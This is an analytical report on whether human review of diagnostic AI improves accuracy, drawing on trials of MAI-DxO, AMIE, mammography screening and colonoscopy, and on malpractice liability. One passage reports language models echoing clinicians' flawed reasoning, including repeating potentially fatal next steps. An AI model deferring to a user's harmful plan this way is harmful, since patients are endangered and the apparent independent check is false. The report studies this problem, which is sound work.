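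Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians do better with AI than without it. They often do. For example, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 cases (75%) with AI assistance and 78 of 120 (65%) without. Such results are a good reason for physicians to use AI, but they don't show that a physician improves on the AI alone, because an AI that was right in 85% of those cases would have done better on its own.

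### The Microsoft study

The AI in most of these trials was weak by current standards. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in Science for MAI-DxO, its step-by-step diagnostic program. The program has a language model act as a panel of doctors who challenge one another.

In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

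The study didn't test physicians reviewing MAI-DxO's answers, so it doesn't show how often they would catch its errors or wrongly override it. Its results do suggest how difficult the review would be. Suppose a doctor as accurate as those in the study reviews 100 of the hard cases, and she is as likely to know the right diagnosis when the AI is wrong as when it is right. She would know the right diagnosis in about 6 of the 17 cases the AI got wrong. On her own, she would have misdiagnosed about 53 of the 83 it got right. Even if she corrected every error she could, her review would do more harm than good if she overrode the AI in more than 6 of those 53 cases.

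On the emergency cases, the clinician has a little more room to improve on the AI. She would know the right answer in about 9 of the 20 cases the AI got wrong, but would have been wrong in about 42 of the 80 it got right.

This calculation may underestimate the doctor, since checking a diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare metabolic disease can still look it up and notice that the patient lacks its main symptom. But that only tells her the AI is wrong, and she still has to find the right diagnosis.

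The choice of physicians also matters. The physicians in the study were generalists, but specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard, a point TechCrunch made that is reported in the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). A specialist would know more than 36% of the answers in her own field, so she would catch more errors and insist on fewer wrong opinions. Hospitals that want a useful check on a system like MAI-DxO may therefore need to send its hard cases to specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

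Other results from 2026 agree with Microsoft's. *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, was right on 78% of complex New England Journal cases in a study published in April. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called Doctorina on 150 artificial primary care consultations in Polish. The program's first choice matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of them, compared with 57% for the eight physicians.

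The gap in Nkansah and colleagues' study shrinks from 25 points to 12 (97.3% against 85.0%) when the alternatives listed in the reference answer also count as correct. Many of the physicians' errors were therefore reasonable possibilities that they had ranked too high. If reviewers' wrong overrides are similar, counting each as a full error exaggerates the harm.

### Whether better AI will make review harmful

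These results support the prediction that, as AI improves, rules requiring a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis will leave accuracy further below what the AI achieves alone. Chanda and colleagues' figures show how this could happen. They used Llama-4 Scout to generate CORA's answers, but when they ran the same system with GPT-5 on a larger set of questions, it was right 93% of the time. If physicians kept catching the AI's errors and wrongly overriding its correct answers at the same rates, the better model would raise their final accuracy from about 83% to 86%, but the gap between their accuracy and the AI's would grow from five percentage points to seven.

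The rates would probably change. Physicians who saw that the program was nearly always right would learn to defer to it, and their review would do less harm to accuracy. In the extreme case they would approve everything, and the review would have no effect on accuracy. A law that required it would then mean paying doctors to approve diagnoses without changing any.

AI could also help the reviewer decide when to disagree. If a program is right 99% of the time when it reports high confidence and 60% of the time when it reports low confidence, a doctor can accept the high-confidence answers and concentrate on the rest. When the program is wrong 40% of the time, almost any competent reviewer will correct many more errors than they introduce. Everett and colleagues see promise in this approach. The preprint of their trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), cites earlier research in which software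 was better at searching large images, while people were better at ambiguous cases that depended on context or experience.

Current programs can be persuasive without being well calibrated, though, as CORA's misleading citations showed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that physicians' accuracy was 5.0 points higher with advice in a language model's standard format and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses, but either gain could have been due to chance.

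### What simulated cases leave out

The best argument for keeping the check is that these studies test AI under conditions that suit it. Someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that real clinicians must take the history, examine the patient and select the tests, which their trial took as given. MAI-DxO and Doctorina had to ask for information, but they got it from a prepared case rather than a real patient, who may be frightened or forget the name of a medicine.

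In practice, an AI could be wrong more often than in a test, and a doctor could catch a larger share of its errors because she has evidence that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of test cases and 25% of real ones, and a doctor catches 40% of its errors in the test but 60% when she can examine the patient. If she also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones in both settings, her review would raise the error rate from 10% to 10.5% in the test but cut it from 25% to just under 14% in the clinic. These numbers are invented, but the idea gets some support from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which the patient's history helped the radiologists but the AI's predictions didn't.

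There is some direct evidence that AI has trouble with uncertainty. According to M3 Global Research, a 2026 study by Rao and others found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are still possible, and concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions alone. AMIE's first-choice accuracy in the Boston clinic, 56%, was also well below the roughly 80% that the best systems reach in simulations, though AMIE is a different program and many of the Boston diagnoses were unconfirmed.

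However, o1 outperformed experienced doctors on real emergency patients in the April study. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) says such models may be most useful early in care, when information is limited. The result weakens the claim that AI succeeds only on tidy written cases, but doesn't refute it, because o1 could not examine anyone and relied on staff records. Epocrates recommends treating these models as an aid until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. Reuters reports that Microsoft's next study, a test of this kind, will have MAI-DxO help triage people in an emergency department waiting room.

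Another defense of the clinician is that diagnosis is only part of the job. The physician Andrew Parsons argues in The Conversation that AI is good at matching symptoms to diseases, but that doctors are better at deciding what to do when the evidence is uncertain. In the trials, however, Doctorina scored 83.7 for its initial treatment plans and the physicians 61.2, and GPT-4 alone did about as well on treatment decisions as physicians using it. But a written case can't test whether a plan suits a patient who lives alone and can't afford the drug unless the case includes those details.

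The argument that a clinician can add evidence the AI lacks holds only if she has such evidence. A family doctor who examines a patient before accepting the AI's diagnosis may notice that the patient is far sicker than his answers suggested. A doctor who approves the same diagnosis from another city, using only the AI's transcript, is in much the same position as the physicians in the simulations, who on the whole did not improve on the AI.

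## How the arrangement of the check changes what it catches

Breast screening programs have tested human review of AI on real patients, on a larger scale than simulated cases allow. In Sweden and Germany, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. The two programs used the AI in very different ways, but neither had a radiologist simply approve the AI's answer.

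### One reader or two

Many screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI program gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

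The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to two readers without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

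| Result | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial shows that these cancers did not become much more common when most women no longer had a second reader.

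Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If some of those would never have caused illness, the rise overstates the benefit. MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are less certain to cause harm.

MASAI is good evidence that a hospital can safely replace some human checking with AI. It is much weaker evidence about what the remaining radiologist contributes, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from the effect of its marks.

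The one radiologist who reads low-scoring scans still has cancers to find. Researchers tested Norwegian mammograms with the same version of the software that MASAI used, and 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored below 10. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read those scans.

### A warning after the radiologist has answered

The German study, PRAIM, is closer to software checking a doctor. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged the least suspicious scans "normal". It showed no assessment for most of the others, but if a radiologist called a highly suspicious scan normal, an alert showed where to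 look again.

After statistical adjustment, the program found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. It recalled women for more tests at almost the same rate in both groups.

The alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls therefore found cancer, compared with fewer than 20% in the study as a whole. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer. If very few did, the radiologists spared hundreds of healthy women a recall. Otherwise, they dismissed some of the AI's most useful warnings. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

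Radiologists' reading of the scans tagged "normal" is closer to an ordinary human check of an AI's answer. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists still read them. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. The check corrected 20 of the AI's mistakes but caused 1,885 false alarms, or about 94 for each cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, the screening program would still have found 16.7% more cancers than standard reading, with 15% fewer recalls.

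That calculation assumes the radiologists found most of the cancers present, and the tag may have made them less careful. They found one cancer for about every 7,700 tagged scans. In the group read without the AI viewer, radiologists found one for every 4,300 scans that the software rated normal. This is weak evidence of automation bias, because there were only 45 such cancers in total. Radiologists may also have preferred the ordinary viewer for scans that worried them, because for part of the study the AI viewer lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult cases.

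PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists could choose which software to use for each scan. Some read the scans the AI had marked "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the researchers had to change their analysis. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the AI software.

### Whether the clinician answers first

PRAIM's radiologists had to commit to an answer before they saw an alert. The obvious reason is to keep clinicians from anchoring on the AI's advice, but they can anchor on their own first opinion instead.

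Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the rule on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They would catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its right answers, which helps only if the AI is wrong fairly often. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

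*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes a more encouraging experiment, in which physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. Physicians who got the AI's advice after making their own initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who got it along with the patient's information, and better at telling right advice from wrong. They had also studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. If diagnosing first has this effect in practice, it could raise the catch rate without raising the wrong-override rate.

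Other results are less favorable to committing first. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, it made almost no difference to how often wrong ratings misled breast radiologists. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the two orders led to similar overall scores, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

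One reason may be that the AI anchored on the doctor's answers. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was told to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases. When the AI went first, its list included all three of a doctor's independent diagnoses in only 3% of cases.

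Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list the right diagnosis when they first saw the reasoning of a clinician who had not thought of it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinicians' suggested next steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal. A doctor who asks such a model to check her plan may therefore mistake a repetition of her own error for independent agreement.

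Newer models were generally less influenced by the clinician's answer, and telling them that the clinician was unsure also reduced its influence. A simpler solution is to record the answer where the AI can't access it. PRAIM's software avoided the problem because it analyzed only the images.

Doctors who make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can also be hard to persuade to change it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists worked in this order. Individual doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses, and either kept the rest or replaced them with other wrong ones. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians, argues that advice given after a doctor has made a diagnosis can feel like a challenge to the doctor's authority, especially to senior experts.

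A hospital could also replace the first of two human readers with the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the final decisions were less accurate with the AI as first reader than with a human (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Image-based explanations, which should help a reviewer spot the AI's errors, did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this is because software often produces its explanation after the prediction, as an approximation of what the model did. Two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways, and a persuasive explanation can raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

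The review also argues that some outputs are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds. To check a paragraph of arguments for a rare disease, a physician has to reason much as she would to diagnose the patient herself. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why AI has helped clinicians more in screening than with written cases. It also suggests that a program should point to the test result or sentence in the record it relied on, so that the doctor can look it up.

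Confidence scores help a reviewer only if they flag most of the errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and labels 800 cases green (confident) and 200 amber (unsure). Without the labels, a doctor catches 50 of the 100 errors. With them, she looks harder at the amber cases and catches 70% of the errors there, but only 20% of the errors in the green cases. If 80 of the errors are amber, she catches 60, ten more than without the labels. If only 50 are amber, she catches 45, five fewer than without the labels.

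In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a randomized trial of 72 physicians trained in using AI. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the intervention combined a figure for the AI's usual accuracy with a color-coded confidence signal for each case.

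PRAIM instead withheld the AI's assessment whenever its confidence was low. The developers set the thresholds so that the software would tag about 60% of scans as normal and raise an alert for 1.5%. Radiologists read the rest without AI help, so a low-confidence assessment couldn't influence them.

Language models don't provide a reliable score of this kind, but a hospital can run the same case many times and see which answers recur. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32% to 5%.

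### Training and warnings

Hospitals often rely on training, perhaps because it is easier to arrange than new software. In Qazi's earlier trial, wrong advice misled physicians even though they had taken a course on AI. Finding out whether such a course helps would require a trial that withholds it from some physicians.

The same problem affects general warnings. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the program could make mistakes, so their trial can't show whether the reminder made any difference.

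Studies conflict on whether knowing that advice comes from a machine helps. The second readers in the breast screening cohort were more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague. But *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers credited it to an AI or to a human expert. Labelling advice "generated by AI" is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

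PRAIM's alerts appeared only when the radiologist and the software disagreed about a particular scan, and they showed her the place in question. A doctor can act on that at once, whereas a general warning that AI is sometimes wrong applies equally to every case she sees.

### Time and caseload

An arrangement that saves time on some cases can let reviewers look more carefully at others. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with no tag, and 99 seconds on those that could trigger an alert. This looks like a sensible use of their time if the tags are right, but a scan wrongly tagged normal gets about half as much time as an untagged one.

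In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of routine scans for blood clots in the lungs, radiologists handled more scans after the AI was introduced but spent about as long on each. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the greater speed did not worsen radiologists' judgment. That is plausible, but reading time is only a rough guide to care, and the researchers have not yet estimated the AI's effects on patients' health.

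Neither study set different time limits for similar radiologists, which would be the best way to measure how haste affects the catch rate. Managers also decide how to use the time that AI frees. With a 44% reduction in workload like MASAI's, a hospital could give radiologists longer for difficult scans, or it could employ fewer radiologists and leave them as rushed as before.

Sorting the cases also changes what the reviewer expects to find. A list of high-scoring mammograms contains many more cancers than an ordinary list, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call a scan suspicious.

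### Sign-off after the conversation

In Google's 2025 study of AMIE, Vedadi and colleagues had physicians sign off on the program's notes and draft messages before patients, played by actors, heard a diagnosis. The same physicians also reviewed notes by early-career doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had interviewed the same actors under the same rules. The reviewers did not know who or what had written each note.

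They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians then compared the diagnoses before and after the edits.

| Author of the note | Author's first diagnosis was right | Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 82% | 7% of scenarios |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63% | 17% |
| Early-career doctors | 53% | 20% |

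The reviewers improved AMIE's diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. They helped more when the original diagnoses were weaker, as expected, because there were more errors to catch and fewer correct diagnoses to override by mistake.

This may be unfair to the reviewers. They often shortened AMIE's long notes, for instance by cutting its reasons for the diagnoses, and the independent physicians may have marked the edited notes down for these omissions. Across all the measures of quality, the edits made no statistically significant difference. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

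Reviewing was hard work even though it took less time than a full consultation. The physicians had long notes to read and could not easily contact the patient when something was missing. The independent raters approved of the reviewing physician's decision in only half of AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, they usually objected to how the physician had edited the note.

The later study in a Boston clinic used live supervision instead. Brodeur and colleagues told the supervising physicians to stop a chat if the patient seemed in danger, became very distressed, asked to end it, or might come to harm because of what AMIE wrote. The physicians never had to stop one, which is reassuring about AMIE but doesn't show how reliably they would notice a dangerous reply. Live supervision also saves no labor, since a doctor has to watch the whole chat. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the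 company Alan, where doctors must rate each of the chat program's replies within 15 minutes.

In Boston, the patient's own doctor provided a second check at the appointment. Raters who didn't know which was which judged the doctors' diagnoses and AMIE's to be about equally good, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors hadn't seen AMIE's plans, so this comparison didn't test how well they would review them. Still, it suggests that a reviewer should spend more effort on the plan than on the diagnosis.

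Under the clinic's routine, a trainee who saw a patient received AMIE's transcript, but the senior doctor supervising the visit did not. The most experienced person involved might therefore never have seen what the AI had told the patient.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch only mistakes she can recognize, so any arrangement that weakens her skill will eventually weaken the check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they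 did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

If the doctors became worse at finding adenomas, they did so remarkably quickly. However, patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, and the later ones may have had fewer adenomas. That could happen if, once AI was available, doctors chose to use it for the patients who seemed most likely to have them. A seasonal change or another trend at the centers could also explain part of the drop. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for the differences they had recorded, but other differences could have contributed to it.

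A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so only the changes within each row below are comparable.

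| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not included | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate seemed to stay higher than before after they stopped using it, but this lasting gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between the patients. The doctors seem to have neither learned much from using AI nor become worse at finding polyps without it.

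The Norwegian trial doesn't settle whether using AI erodes doctors' unaided skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and a moderate loss of skill would fit the results. AI also didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish result is weak evidence of erosion, but it is a reason to keep measuring unaided skill.

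Even a real loss of skill might be acceptable if patients always had the benefit of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, a larger change than the Polish decline. The loss would matter when the software was unavailable, or when it missed something and the doctor was the only safeguard.

### How a hospital could test its reviewers

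A hospital or regulator could test reviewers by planting known errors among their ordinary cases. Researchers have often planted errors in experiments. For example, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays without AI and later with AI results. Twelve of the AI results were deliberately wrong, with eight false alarms and four misses.

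A hospital would need to plant far fewer errors than that, or its staff would learn to distrust the software. If one case in 100 had a planted error, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would get 50 tests, and she would need most of them for a useful score. With only 20 tests, someone who catches half of these errors on average could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. Pooling results across a department would be more practical.

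Override rates are much easier to collect, and researchers have measured them in routine care. In the study of lung clots, radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases it called negative and 84% of those it called positive. They were more skeptical at first, rejecting 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year. Male radiologists were six percentage points more likely than female ones to overrule a positive result. A hospital can use differences like these to decide where to look, but they don't show who is right, because a radiologist who rejects many of the AI's findings may be correcting its false alarms or missing clots. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends override rates as a possible safety measure, along with regular tests of clinicians working without AI, but says both still need validation.

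A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because doctors may agree with an AI without being influenced by it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients in which researchers looked for this influence. They tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the doctor had received an AI report before the consultation, and did little better than chance. The doctors evidently weren't copying the report, but this doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

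In a blind second read, another clinician examines a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision, and a panel settles any disagreements. Screening programs already do something similar on a large scale, with two radiologists usually reading each mammogram independently. In PRAIM, 152,970 women had one reader who used the AI viewer and one who didn't. Comparing the two readers' answers on the same scans could show how the AI changed what the reader who used it caught, although radiologists could choose their viewer, which would complicate the comparison.

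The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer agreed with the AI. Utah's prescription pilot sent a renewal to a second doctor only when the first had questioned it, so the second doctor never saw the mistakes that the first doctor and the AI had both missed.

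## Who answers for a wrong diagnosis that a human approved

Human review might be worth keeping even where it adds more errors than it removes, because it leaves someone to answer for the diagnosis. Low catch rates can't refute this justification, since a doctor can answer for a mistake that she failed to catch. It depends on three premises:

1. Patients need someone who can explain a diagnosis, answer questions about it and face legal liability if it is wrong.
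2. Software cannot do these things.
3. A clinician who reviews the software's output can.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and some patients in workshops have said they want this kind of accountability. But explanation and compensation can come from different sources. A hospital's insurer can pay a woman whose cancer was missed, but it can't tell her why it was missed. A second radiologist can review the scan and explain what the first one missed, though he had no part in the mistake and owes her nothing. Patients may need someone to do each task without needing the reviewer to do them all.

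### How malpractice law treats the reviewer

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that, in both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. A doctor breaches the duty, roughly, by failing to do what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. American juries decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert.

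A doctor who follows wrong AI advice has no automatic defense. Suppose a program reports that a patient's lungs are clear, a radiologist signs the report, and a tumor on the scan grows for another year. The patient has to show that a careful radiologist would have noticed the tumor and that earlier treatment would have helped. The program's opinion is only one of the circumstances that bear on whether the radiologist was careful. Crootof, Kaminski and Price wrote in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a physician who goes along with an incorrect diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer, though they called the law uncertain. The law is still uncertain, and Bettelheim reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) that there are few precedents for how AI changes liability in fields like radiology.

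The same test applies if the program marks the tumor and the radiologist dismisses the mark, but the patient now has better evidence. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, so her lawyer may be able to show the jury the mark that the radiologist dismissed. Jurors find misses hard to excuse even without such a mark. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that even laypeople can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and that they are hard to convince that a trained specialist should be forgiven for missing it.

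Courts also see only some of a reviewer's decisions. If she rightly dismisses a false alarm, the patient is not harmed and nobody sues, so she gets no legal credit for catching the error.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might react to these situations in a study that NEJM AI published in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people considered two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the other against a radiologist who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers varied what the AI had found and told some participants how often it made mistakes.

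When the AI had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff, and 78.7% did when it had flagged the cancer. Bettelheim reports that both shares were lower if the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist if they knew the AI's error rate, which is reasonable, since ignoring a program that often raises false alarms is weaker evidence of carelessness. Bernstein warned that missing something the AI had found "could be worse" for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

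Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's next experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, which tested whether the order of work matters. The 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after the flag. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

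In both versions, the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient was equally harmed. Participants gave her credit for the effort, and the legal test similarly depends on care rather than results. A hospital could therefore lower its legal risk by having radiologists read first, even if, as in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, this barely helps them avoid the AI's mistakes.

Experiments on treatment decisions also suggest that AI's agreement protects doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants thought it more reasonable for the doctor to accept the advice than to reject it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, they judged the doctor about the same either way, although legal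 scholars had predicted that following such advice would increase doctors' risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The patient had ovarian cancer and received either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the results by the dose the patient received.

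| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and the same harm, every group rated the doctor higher when the AI had agreed with her. American adults rated her 0.42 points higher for either dose. Among German adults, the difference was statistically significant only for the standard dose, and among German physicians, only for the nonstandard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, which seems right. But these results suggest that a reviewer takes on more risk whenever she disagrees with the AI, even though she is supposed to disagree when it is wrong.

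Mock jurors who read a short description may not decide as a real jury would after days of testimony and argument. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, but jurors' opinions still matter because lawyers negotiate settlements with a possible verdict in mind.

Reviewers who respond to this risk will check less well. The screening program from the start of this report flagged 140 people, 95 of them healthy. A radiologist gains little by correctly dismissing a flag, but could be sued if she dismisses one wrongly. If she protects herself by referring all 140 people for more tests, she corrects none of the 95 false alarms. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein worries that such "defensive medicine" will raise costs and make patients anxious.

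The experiments also reveal a problem with the argument that a doctor's signature guarantees someone will answer for a mistake. Errors get past a human check when the AI is wrong and the reviewer agrees with it. Mock jurors were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable in these cases than when the AI had warned her. A patient whose tumor both the software and the doctor missed may therefore find it harder to win a lawsuit against the doctor.

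### Where the developer's and the hospital's liability begins

The patient could sue the software's maker instead. Under product liability law, she would have to show that the software was defective, for instance because of an unsafe design or inadequate warnings, and that the defect caused her injury. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that causation is hard to prove when nobody can tell how the software reached its answer.

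A human reviewer makes the patient's case against the developer even harder, because the developer can argue that the doctor made the final decision. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama where this argument worked. The developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the United Kingdom and Ireland, also found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for medical AI.

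That reluctance may be fading. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But he was speaking of AI generally, and a diagnostic product is a harder case than most when a doctor signs every report.

A hospital can be liable for its own negligence as well as for that of its employees. It chooses the software and sets the workload, so it could be at fault for buying a poorly tested product or for giving a radiologist fifteen seconds per report. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians from liability when a patient is injured by an AI product that the physician used as intended. Under the AMA's policy, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be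 responsible for harm caused by that product's errors. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and publish data on how their products perform.

In one of the AMA's examples, software makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to verify what data it used. Blaming her would probably achieve little. But the AMA also insists that physicians must oversee AI whenever it is used in patient care. If the law shielded them broadly, patients would have an overseer who was not liable for what she approved, and the only reasons to require one would be the errors she catches or the explanations she gives. A narrower shield, for tools that doctors must use and cannot check, would avoid most of this problem.

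### Whether software leaves nobody to blame

The second premise is true of software, but the company behind it can pay damages and lose its license to sell. According to Crootof and colleagues, the maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, carries malpractice insurance because no clinician interprets the result. Patients therefore don't need a human reviewer, at least for compensation.

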